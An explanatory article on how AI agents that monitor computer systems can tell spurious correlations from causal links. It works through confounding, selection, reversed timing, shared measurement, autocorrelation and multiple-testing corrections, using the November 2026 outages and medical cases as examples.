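# Can AI agents tell spurious correlations from causal links before they act?

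## Correlation and the effect of acting

Two quantities are correlated when the value of one carries information about the likely value of the other. A causal link means that changing one quantity changes the other. Confusing the two has become a practical concern because companies now let AI agents monitor and repair computer systems. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools, reads the results and may change the system. Suppose it finds that errors are frequent whenever extra servers are running. Switching those servers off makes sense if they cause the errors. It is useless if the correlation is a coincidence, and harmful if the servers are running because the system is under strain and needs them.

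### The outages of November 2026

People faced this kind of puzzle in November 2026, when several large American computer systems failed in under a week. Microsoft 365 failed first, and people in more than 70 countries lost their email. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, grounded departing flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase customers had delayed transactions on 16 November, and the next day Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's largest spy agency, lost services. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a link between the failures, or of a cyberattack. They date the Microsoft failure to 11 November, but Microsoft (2026)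 gives the 12th in its own incident report.

Each organisation had its own explanation. Microsoft found a defect in one of its updates, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update. Walker (2026) reports in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that Chase blamed an internal software bug and the FAA blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some of the NSA's systems had failed to come back up after staff patched them against flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Several unnamed sources gave the same account in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. AI tools had helped to find the flaws a month earlier, and organisations everywhere were hurrying to install fixes before attackers could exploit them. Because hurried updates can break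 systems, a rush to patch could raise the rate of outages in many places at once without any one outage causing another.

This is at most a partial explanation. Microsoft's faulty update dates from July, months before the PHP alert. The company said that neither AI nor agents caused its outage, though it did not disclose what the update was for. Nobody has publicly shown a connection to the PHP fixes for Chase or Apple.

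### What a monitoring agent sees

Computer systems record data about their own operation, which engineers call telemetry. It includes metrics (numbers sampled at intervals, such as a processor's load), logs (time-stamped lines of text), traces (the path of one request through the programs that served it) and events such as a restart or the release of new code. A stream is a series of measurements or records over time from one part of a system, such as one server's error count.

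The harness, the program that feeds the model data and carries out its actions, may pass an alert to the agent along with tools for querying the telemetry streams. The agent looks for streams that changed at about the same time, guesses at the fault, and proposes or takes a step such as restarting a service or undoing an update. All the telemetry it reads comes from a system running under its usual rules, and those rules often make two streams move together. For example, automatic controls start servers when load rises, and traffic managers divert requests when a server stops answering.

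Such a rule can cause the damage when it rests on a wrong assumption about causes, as it did at Microsoft. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes the outage, drawing on the company's preliminary report. The July update made gateway servers freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where it was milder. In November, Teams traffic shifted onto the gateways that also carried email while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service, and servers began to fail. Each time a server failed, the system sent its traffic to one that was still working, and the added load froze that one as well. Over four fifths of the servers stopped responding within two hours.

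Diverting traffic from a failed server makes sense if servers fail for separate reasons. Here they all had the same defect, and extra load triggered it. The controls were ordinary automation, not an AI agent. But an agent that diverts traffic because one server is down and its neighbours are healthy is also assuming that servers fail for separate reasons.

### Observing and setting

Standard notation distinguishes observing a variable from changing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y under an intervention, which sets X to x regardless of its usual causes. In the broad sense, X and Y are correlated when P(Y | X = x) varies with x. If P(Y | do(X = x)) also varies with x, X has a causal effect on Y. A correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other.

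To get from one kind of probability to the other, an analyst needs a model of how the data arise. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A structural causal model adds the mechanisms. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, a test of causal reasoning for agents that analyse data, use the usual definition, in which every variable has an equation of the form

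Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ).

Paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes, its "parents" in the graph, and Uᵢ for a disturbance that covers everything the model leaves out. Together, the equations and the distribution of the disturbances determine the distribution of the data an observer would record. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged.

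### The autoscaler

An autoscaler is a program that adds servers when a service gets busy. Suppose load is high in half of all periods, and an imperfect autoscaler adds servers with probability 0.9 under high load and 0.1 under low load. Under high load, errors occur with probability 0.5 without extra servers and 0.4 with them. Under low load, the error probabilities are 0.10 without extra servers and 0.05 with them.

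So extra servers help at any level of load. In the causal graph, load has an arrow to extra servers and another to errors, and extra servers have an arrow to errors. Over 2,000 periods the expected counts are these:

| Load | Periods with extra servers | With errors | Periods without extra servers | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 360 | 100 | 50 |
| Low | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| All | 1,000 | 365 | 1,000 | 140 |

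An agent that compares only the server and error streams sees the bottom row. Errors appear in 36.5% of periods with extra servers and in 14% of periods without. If the agent treats this difference as cause and effect, it would conclude that the extra servers more than double the error rate and that removing them permanently would lower it to 14%.

To find out what removal would really do, write L for load, A for extra servers and E for errors. The observed rate with extra servers is an average over the two levels of load:

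P(E | A = 1) = 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365.

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 are the shares of high and low load *among periods with extra servers*. They are lopsided because the autoscaler responds to load. Under an intervention the autoscaler's equation is gone, the presence of extra servers carries no information about load, and the weights go back to the plain frequencies of high and low load, which are one half each:

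P(E | do(A = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

P(E | do(A = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.300.

Always adding servers gives errors in 22.5% of periods, and never adding them gives 30%. When the autoscaler is left alone, the rate is 25.25%, the average of 36.5% and 14%. The agent that trusts the correlation removes the servers and expects the rate to fall to 14%, but it rises to 30%.

Load is a confounder here, a common cause of the two variables being compared. If a stream records load, the agent can correct for it by comparing periods with equal load. It finds 40% against 50% in the high-load row and 5% against 10% in the low-load row, then averages over the two load levels as above. If no stream records load, the confounder is hidden and the agent has only the bottom row. That row would look the same in a system where load played no part and the extra servers caused the errors.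 The effect is then not identifiable, meaning that no calculation on the available data can recover it, however much data there is.

Hidden confounders can also make a harmful act look less harmful than it is. In a scenario that Leban and colleagues wrote for their test, farmers in a dry region decide whether to irrigate, and irrigation washes soil away. They are more likely to irrigate fields with permeable subsoil, but nobody has measured the permeability. These fields also erode less to begin with, because water sinks in instead of running off. The irrigated fields are therefore disproportionately the ones that would have eroded least anyway, so comparing them with unirrigated fields understates the damage from irrigation.

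### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder. The lowest level, association, includes questions such as how often errors occur when extra servers are running. The second level, intervention, includes questions such as how often errors would occur if someone always ran extra servers. The highest level, counterfactuals, concerns particular cases that have already happened. For example, if errors occurred last night under high load without extra servers, would extra servers have prevented them?

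Data on one level are not, in general, enough to answer questions on the level above. The autoscaler example shows this for association and intervention, and it can be extended to show it for counterfactuals. Suppose that under high load a disturbance U, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, determines whether errors occur. Without extra servers they occur if U is below 0.5, and with extra servers if U is below 0.4. Errors occurred last night without extra servers, so U was below 0.5. Extra servers would have prevented them only if U was between 0.4 and 0.5, which has a one in five chance given that U was below 0.5.

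Now suppose that there are two independent disturbances, one that matters when extra servers are running and another that matters when they are not. The error rates stay at 0.4 and 0.5, but last night's errors are no longer evidence about what would have happened with extra servers, so the chance that extra servers would have prevented them is 60%. Both models produce the same table and predict the same results for any experiment in which someone adds or removes servers. They differ only in how likely it is that extra servers would have prevented last night's errors. An agent deciding what to do next needs to know the effect of an intervention, while a review of a past incident often requires a counterfactual, which is harder to establish.

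### Three questions in one

To tell a spurious correlation from a causal link before acting, an agent must judge whether the association is real or due to chance, whether a real association is causal, and whether there is enough evidence to act.

The November outages may not reflect a real pattern. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that collects users' complaints about services, logged 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times a typical week. But complaints measure how many people an outage affected, and Microsoft alone accounted for nearly 3.9 million of them. The number of outages was less unusual. Downdetector counts an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. There were four that week, compared with an average of slightly more than one. If large outages occur independently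 at a rate of 1.2 a week, the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, gives four or more in about 3.4% of weeks, or one or two weeks a year. The preceding year had at least two other such weeks, one of them at Christmas. The count over 30 days was ordinary because October had been quiet. Mark Giles, who directs research at Downdetector's parent company, called the week "a bit of a coincidence", which is a reasonable interpretation of these numbers.

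The autoscaler is the reverse case. If the periods are independent of one another, then with 1,000 on each side, the gap between 36.5% and 14% is about twelve times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. That is too large to be due to chance. The association is real, but the agent has misread it, and more data would only make the agent surer of it. A significance test can rule out chance, but it can't show what effect the servers have. Several mechanisms besides a common cause can produce misleading associations like this.

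The evidence about what caused the outages is uneven. It is fairly direct for the NSA, since the official who oversees the intelligence agencies named the maintenance work that took the network down. The evidence is weaker for the broader theory that a rush to patch caused the week's outages as a whole. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush, and Clayton told a House committee on 18 November that the rate of patching and upgrading was rising, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*. A rising rate of patching makes more outages plausible, but it does not tie any particular outage to a patch. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. In Downdetector's US and British data, large outages have become rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. This is some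 evidence against patching as a major cause, though the rush is recent and Downdetector's data do not show why outages happen.

Whether to act depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose the agent with the autoscaler assigns probability p to the extra servers causing the errors, and 1 − p to load explaining the correlation. Removing the servers would lower the error rate by 11.25 percentage points in the first case and raise it by 4.75 in the second, so it would lower the expected error rate whenever p is above 4.75 / (4.75 + 11.25), or about 30%. If the error rate were all that mattered, and the agent had no easier way to find out more, it could sensibly remove the servers even if it thought the correlation was probably spurious. If the harm were twenty times as large, because overloaded servers may bring one another down as Microsoft's did, the agent would need to be about 89%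 sure that the extra servers cause the errors.

The same reasoning applies to the officials' options in November. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the administration would talk to companies about warning their customers before big upgrades. Such a warning has little downside and is useful even if the outages were a coincidence, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. Holding back the patches would require far stronger evidence, because attackers are already scanning for the flaws they fix.

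## How two streams can move together when neither drives the other

In the autoscaler example, load drove both the number of servers and the number of errors. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalized this explanation into the principle that when two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. An agent could use the principle to decide what to look for. But the common cause may be somewhere unlikely, such as the monitoring equipment. Incident records also routinely produce a kind of misleading correlation that can arise without a common cause.

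### A hidden common cause

In the graph X ← Z → Y, an unrecorded variable Z drives both streams. Two services may slow down together because a third program has used up the memory on the machine they share. Z can also be a shared network link, the time of day, or a code release that reaches several services at once.

A shared cause is hard to recognize when a direct link would be just as believable. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) uses a simplified model of the circulation in which breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, and neither affects the other. An analyst who records only heart rate and blood pressure may find that one helps predict the other and infer a causal link, but changing the heart rate in the model would not change blood pressure.

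If the agent can get a record of Z, it can correct for Z as it would for load, and the association should disappear. Without a record, it can look for places where Z differs. If Z is a shared machine, the agent can check whether the two services still slow down together when they run on separate machines. If Z is a release, it can compare servers that have the new code with those that don't.

Holding Z constant also removes the association between X and Y in the chain X → Z → Y, where X does cause Y. Elvira discusses a chain like this, in which changing an early variable changes a later one, but only through a variable in between. The chain and the common-cause graph imply the same pattern of correlations among the three streams, so the agent needs some other source of information to tell whether Z drives X or X drives Z.

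### Selection

Suppose a full disk and an expired certificate each occur on 10% of days, independently of each other, and engineers open an incident whenever either occurs. Over 1,000 days the expected counts are these:

| | Expired certificate | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | 10 | 90 |
| Disk not full | 90 | 810 |

Across all days, the disk is full 10% of the time whether or not the certificate has expired. But the incident archive leaves out the 810 days with neither fault. Among the 190 incidents, the disk is full in 10% of those with an expired certificate and in 100% of those without one. The correlation between the two faults within the archive is −0.9. An agent that learns from past incidents could conclude that expired certificates prevent full disks.

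The graph is disk → incident ← certificate. A variable with arrows from two or more causes is a collider, and selecting cases by a collider's value typically makes its causes correlated even when they are otherwise independent. According to *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), the philosopher David Papineau counts such correlations among the apparent exceptions to Reichenbach's principle. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) gives the familiar survivorship example of returning aircraft, whose damage is concentrated in certain places because aircraft hit elsewhere did not come back. Similarly, a server that crashes before it can send its logs is missing from the telemetry.

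Selection is harder to notice when it happens before the study begins. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, followed some women who chose their own treatment and assigned others at random. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) reports that early analyses of the first group suggested that combined hormone therapy after the menopause protected against heart disease and stroke, while the randomised trial found that it raised the risk. Many of the treated women in the first group had started therapy before they enrolled. Women who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting never entered the treatment group, so it disproportionately included women who had come through that period unharmed.

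The remedy is to look at the cases that the selection left out, which for the incident archive means also sampling telemetry from quiet days. Experiments do not automatically solve the problem, because their subjects are often selected too. For example, companies test changes to a mobile app on existing users. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) shows that causal discovery algorithms, which infer causal graphs from data, give wrong results when they do not account for this kind of selection, even if the data is experimental.

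Even a sensible rule about data quality can bias a sample. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of a standard scale of illness had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, the healthiest. Researchers who include only patients with plenty of data therefore select for sicker patients. An agent that ignores servers with sparse logs may bias its sample in a similar way.

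### Propagation from one fault

Many online services consist of dozens of small programs, or microservices, that call one another to answer each request. A fault in one spreads to the programs that depend on it. Suppose a database slows down. Checkout and search both query it, so they slow down too, and the website's front end, which calls both, starts to time out. The causal graph is database → checkout → front end and database → search → front end.

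All four streams get worse together, which makes six correlated pairs. Only the correlation between checkout and search is spurious. The other five reflect real causal links, but an agent can still choose the wrong action. Checkout's slowness delays the front end, so making checkout fast would help, but restarting it doesn't make it fast because the slow database slows it down again. The intervention do(checkout = fast) is not an action the agent can take directly.

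Traces are the best evidence here, since they record when each call started and how long it took. If checkout spends nearly all its time waiting for the database, the delay comes from the database. This works only where one service calls the other. Two services that never call each other may still compete for the same processor. *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), which covers cars that run on microservices, warns that tracing may then fail to find the path the delay takes. Microsoft's outage in November combined propagation with a common cause. Each failed server overloaded the next, but only because they all had the same defect.

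### Reversed direction

Here Y causes X, but the agent infers that X causes Y. This mistake is easy to make when the effect appears in the telemetry before its cause.

Measurement delays can make an effect show up before its cause. Suppose a disk's response time jumps from 10 to 100 milliseconds, and an alert fires when the five-minute average passes 50. That alert takes more than two minutes to fire. The slow disk also causes errors, which another program counts every few seconds, so the alert for errors fires almost at once.

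Mismatched clocks can also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If a database fails at 12:00:00 and a web server starts reporting errors two seconds later, but the web server's clock is five seconds slow, its first error is logged at 11:59:57. The effect appears three seconds before the cause. The agent can detect this by finding a message that both machines logged. If the logged arrival time is earlier than the logged sending time, the clocks disagree.

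Coarse sampling can also obscure the direction of influence. In 1976, Tiao and Wei showed that adding up data over longer intervals can make a one-way influence look mutual, as *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) reports how much directional signal survives. In a simulated system with fast dynamics, the signal fell to 63% of its original size when the analysis combined two periods into one, to 11% with five periods and to 1.4% with ten. In a slow system, it first rose to 119% and then fell to 28%. A one-way influence may therefore be present in minute-by-minute data but seem to lose its direction in hourly data.

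Tests can also miss a real link if they don't look back far enough. In a simulation in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* (2026), one signal drove another with a delay of about 50 samples, and standard tests could not reliably detect the link when they looked back fewer than 50 samples. An agent that considers only the last few minutes could similarly miss a slow cause and blame something that changed more recently.

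### Shared measurement

Two readings can also move together because of how they were produced. Suppose a collector, the program that gathers readings from many machines, freezes for a minute and then delivers two minutes' worth of counts at once. Every stream that passes through it dips and then spikes, although nothing happened to the machines. In the graph, arrows run from the collector to each reading, but not to the quantities being measured. If the collector is the cause, the pattern should also appear in unrelated streams that pass through it, but not in streams that reach the agent by another route.

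A common denominator has the same effect without any malfunction. Let E be the errors and C the processor time used by overnight maintenance jobs, and let R be the number of customer requests. Suppose all three are independent. A dashboard that divides everything by the number of requests shows E/R and C/R, and

log(E/R) = log E − log R, and log(C/R) = log C − log R.

If the three logarithms have the same variance σ², each log ratio has variance 2σ², and the two log ratios have covariance σ² because they share log R. Their correlation is σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5. The statistician Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" for this case in 1897. The correlation disappears when the agent compares the raw counts.

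The timing of measurements can affect the data as much as the instrument does. Researchers once attributed a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, later work found that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

### Asthma and the 4 a.m. blood test

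Medicine has dealt with these problems for longer than computer operations has, and two of its cases are especially similar to what an agent faces.

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their risk below average. They found the same pattern with a newer method in data on 14,199 patients.

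If this explanation is right, the graph is asthma → intensive care → survival, and the correlation is causal, not spurious. The model correctly estimated the probability of death for asthma patients *under the care they were getting*. The hospital needed the probability under do(treat at home), which removes the intensive care. An agent could make the same mistake with a service that has a history of crashing. Engineers give the service spare servers, so it rarely fails, and the agent concludes that it is reliable enough to run without them.

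The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers kept them out of clinical trials because they could not see what other rules like the asthma rule the networks had learned. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could see the rule and correct it.

Caruana and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation without testing it, and later evidence suggests that it may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of the 2,327 without asthma. Admission to intensive care cannot explain this difference, because all the patients were admitted. Doctors may admit asthma patients when they are less ill, which would be selection, or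 something about asthma or its treatment may help. The study covers a different illness and includes few patients with asthma. None of these explanations would make it safe to send asthma patients with pneumonia home.

The other case concerns when doctors order tests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each laboratory test, they compared how well its result and its timing predicted survival three years later. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last such test. Of the 174 tests where either improved on age, sex and race alone, timing was the better predictor for 118.

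The time of a blood test can help predict whether a patient survives because illness is a common cause of both middle-of-the-night testing and later death. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high one. Doctors generally order blood tests in the middle of the night only for patients they are worried about, and nobody would expect moving the test to the afternoon to save a patient. The association weakens but does not disappear when the comparison is limited to patients in the same setting, such as those staying in hospital.

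This kind of correlation may not hold elsewhere because it depends on local habits. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, trained models on intensive-care patients at one institution. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions for later patients there but gave no clear benefit at 204 other hospitals. Trends in the measurements themselves remained useful in both settings. When models were trained on many hospitals, however, timing and frequency did improve predictions, even at hospitals the models had not seen.

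Further analysis of the same records cannot always separate the illness from the doctors' decisions. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) that if the decision to test depends on the quantity being tested, the records are not enough to determine how that quantity is distributed among untested patients. Testing everyone removes the problem. For the same reason, an agent can trust metrics that a system samples on a fixed schedule more than detailed logs that engineers switch on when they suspect trouble.

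### "It came first and moved with it, so it caused it"

Agents and engineers often argue from time order. The argument depends on several premises, and each can fail.

Changes may appear in an agent's telemetry in a different order from the one in which they happened, because of delays, clocks and sampling. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tested how useful time order is to an agent diagnosing failures from half an hour of telemetry. The agent's instructions included a rule to favour whichever candidate cause had become abnormal earliest. When they deleted the rule, the number of cases it solved completely rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and its typical error in estimating when the fault occurred fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suspect that the telemetry often began while the system was still recovering from a previous fault,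 so the earliest abnormality belonged to that fault. This was a single run on one system, without a significance test, but it suggests that treating the earliest change as the cause can mislead an agent. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) uses the first abnormal reading more cautiously, to mark when the failure began without assuming that it shows where.

The two streams may be associated in the system itself, or the association may come from how incidents were selected or from shared measurement. It may also be a coincidence, which becomes likely when an agent compares thousands of streams.

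If the recorded times are right, a later event did not cause an earlier one, but the expectation of the later event may have. A scheduler that adds servers at 8:55 because traffic usually rises at 9:00 makes it look as if servers attract customers. Doctors also order tests because they suspect a disease they have not yet diagnosed. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, checked whether such suspicions explained their model's success at predicting complications from blood tests. They left out every complication recorded within 90 days of the last test. The model's accuracy fell somewhat for most complications, most of all for bacterial infections, but stayed better than chance for all of them. Suspicion shortly before a diagnosis therefore does not fully explain the model's success, though suspicions that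 doctors had held for longer could still have contributed.

Inferring that one stream drives another because its past helps predict the other assumes that nothing else drives both. A common cause can break this assumption by reaching one stream sooner than the other. Suppose the load on a database varies randomly from minute to minute with variance 1. It affects checkout's response time one minute later and search's two minutes later, and each response time also has independent noise with variance 1. Predicting search's response time from its own past leaves an error variance of 2. Adding checkout's past reduces this to 1.5, because checkout's response time a minute ago reflects the load that is about to affect search.

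Checkout therefore "Granger-causes" search in this two-stream comparison. The economist Clive Granger's widely used test checks whether the past of one stream improves predictions of another beyond what the other available streams provide. Yet changing checkout will not affect search. As *Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) states, "temporal prediction alone is not causation". If the agent also has the database's load, the error variance falls to 1 and checkout no longer improves the prediction.

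Even when a change in the first stream caused the change in the second, reversing the first now may not reverse the second. For example, a burst of traffic may fill a queue that stays full after the traffic subsides. Blocking further traffic will do little for the requests already waiting, so the agent has to clear the queue instead.

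## False links when thousands of streams are compared

A thousand streams make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Statisticians judge a correlation by its p-value, the probability that unrelated streams would show one at least as strong, and usually call it significant if that probability is below 5%. If none of the thousand streams are related and an agent tests every pair at that threshold, it will report about 25,000 false links.

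Checking for time lags multiplies the number of tests. An agent that also checks whether either stream follows the other by up to ten minutes runs 21 tests per pair, or about 10.5 million in all, and can expect about 524,000 false positives. Many will come from the same pairs, because neighbouring lags give similar results, but each extra lag gives an unrelated pair another chance to look linked.

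Few agents test every pair of streams explicitly, but an agent that starts from one alert and searches the other 999 streams for something that moved at the same time still makes 999 comparisons. At a 5% significance threshold, about 50 unrelated streams will seem to match.

### What share of the findings are true

The share of reported links that are real depends on how common real links are. Let π be the proportion of pairs with a real link, w the power of the test (the probability that it detects a real link) and α the threshold. Then

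share of findings that are true = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α).

Suppose an agent tests about 500,000 pairs of streams, 1 pair in 1,000 is really linked, and the test detects 80% of real links. The agent finds about 400 of the 500 real links. At a 5% significance threshold, it also reports about 25,000 false links, so only 1.6% of its findings are true. At a 0.1% threshold, if the test still detects 80% of real links, the agent reports about 500 false links and 44% of its findings are true.

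That second figure assumes that the power stays at 80% when the threshold is tightened from 5% to 0.1%, which takes a little over twice as much data. With the same data, the power would fall to about 31%. The agent would find 156 of the real links, and about 24% of its findings would be true.

In production systems, a loose threshold can cause many false alerts even on a single stream. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, analysed nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without any failure. Many of these alerts came from thresholds set within the range of normal fluctuation, or from scheduled restarts.

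False alarms are less common among alerts that become incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents raised by automatic monitors in generative AI services and 3.8% in other cloud services. Like the 1.6% and 44% above, these are shares of the findings and should not be compared with a 5% threshold. They are low partly because engineers choose what a monitor watches. A rule that fires when more than 4% of calls fail over an hour has a much higher base rate of real problems than arbitrary pairs of streams have of real links. The figures also measure only whether something was wrong, and an agent can be right about that and still blame the wrong cause.

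### Autocorrelation

The calculations so far assume that the test errs 5% of the time on unrelated streams. The standard test for a correlation has that error rate only if successive readings are independent, and telemetry readings usually aren't. For example, a server that is busy now will probably be busy in a minute. The correlation between a stream's readings and the ones immediately before them is called its lag-one autocorrelation.

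Take two unrelated streams, x and y, each with mean 0, variance 1 and lag-one autocorrelation φ. Suppose the correlation between readings k minutes apart is φᵏ, as it is when each reading depends on the past only through the reading before it. Over n readings, the correlation between the streams is roughly

r = (1/n) Σ xₜyₜ.

Its average is zero because the streams are independent. Its variance is the sum, over every pair of times s and t, of the expected value of xₛxₜ times that of yₛyₜ, divided by n². Each product equals φ^(2|s−t|), so for long streams

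Var(r) ≈ (1/n)(1 + 2φ² + 2φ⁴ + …) = (1/n) × (1 + φ²)/(1 − φ²).

If the readings were independent, the variance of the correlation would be 1/n. For φ = 0.95, the variance is 19.5 times as large. A day of one-minute readings (1,440) therefore carries as much information about the correlation as 1,440 / 19.5 ≈ 74 independent readings. If both streams drift upwards together by chance, they stay up for a while, so the ordinary test counts that one coincidence many times.

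Under the ordinary test, a correlation counts as a link when r is beyond ±1.96/√1,440, or ±0.052. But the standard deviation of r is actually 1/√74, or 0.116, so the cut-off is only 0.44 standard deviations from zero. If r is normally distributed, it falls beyond the cut-off about 66% of the time. If all thousand streams were like this, a nominal 5% test would produce about 328,000 false links instead of 25,000.

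To correct for autocorrelation, the agent computes an effective sample size, here 74, and uses it in place of n, which moves the cut-off to about ±0.23. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) confirms that the correlation is approximately normal around zero for long streams of this kind. Climate researchers use the short formula above, for example in *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* gives a version for streams with other patterns of autocorrelation, which multiplies the two streams' autocorrelations at each lag and adds up the products. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, explain that the same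 problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers infer connections between regions from correlated signals.

The formula multiplies the two streams' autocorrelations, so the inflation disappears if either stream has none. An agent can therefore forecast one stream from its own past and correlate the forecast errors with the other stream. If the forecasts capture all of that first stream's autocorrelation, the ordinary test works again.

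### Trends and random walks

As φ approaches 1, the variance given by the formula grows without limit. At φ = 1, the stream is a random walk, in which each reading equals the previous one plus an independent random change. The length of a queue can behave like this for long periods when arrivals and departures roughly balance.

The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that independent series of this kind are often strongly correlated, and he called these "nonsense correlations". Granger and Newbold (1974) pointed out that many economic series are close to random walks. They simulated pairs of independent random walks and applied a standard regression test with a nominal 5% error rate. The test indicated a relationship 76% of the time. Peter Phillips worked out the limiting distributions in 1986 (Johansen, 2007, *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*).

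More data does not help, because the correlation between two independent random walks stays just as erratic however long they run. A random walk of 10,000 steps, scaled to fit the same page, looks much like one of 100 steps, with a few big swings. Meanwhile, the ordinary test's cut-off shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so its false-positive rate approaches 100%. Switching to a measure that also picks up curved relationships does not help either. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) proves that one such measure, distance correlation, also fails to settle at zero for independent random walks.

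Steady trends have a similar effect. If two unrelated disks each fill by about a gigabyte an hour, the correlation between their levels will be close to 1. But their hourly changes will be uncorrelated, as will the steps of independent random walks, so comparing changes instead of levels removes this kind of false link. It can also hide a real link when two streams move together over weeks but their minute-to-minute changes are mostly noise.

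### Correcting for the number of tests

Once each p-value is valid, the agent can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests m. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most the sum of the chances for each test, m × α/m = α, even if the tests depend on one another. For 499,500 pairs and α = 5%, each p-value must be below about one in ten million.

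That is often stricter than necessary. An agent that wants a list of leads to investigate may tolerate a few false ones. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps it below a chosen limit q as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kq/m.
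3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is within its limit.
4. Report that finding and all those with smaller p-values.

If the agent reports every result with a p-value up to t, it should expect at most about mt false findings. If it reports k findings, the estimated false share is mt/k. The procedure reports as many findings as it can while keeping this estimate at or below q.

Benjamini–Hochberg has a proof for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence. Correlations between streams can depend on one another in more complicated ways, since every stream appears in 999 pairs. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction covers any form of dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Here are the limits for ten tests with q = 5%:

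| Rank k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |

The other four p-values are 0.19 or more and fail under every method. Without correction, the agent would report six links. Bonferroni applies the same limit of 0.005 to every p-value, which leaves two links. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five. It includes the fourth, which misses its own limit, because the fifth has a larger p-value and meets its limit. Benjamini–Yekutieli leaves only one. It can be stricter than Bonferroni when there are few findings, and for 499,500 pairs it divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by about 13.7.

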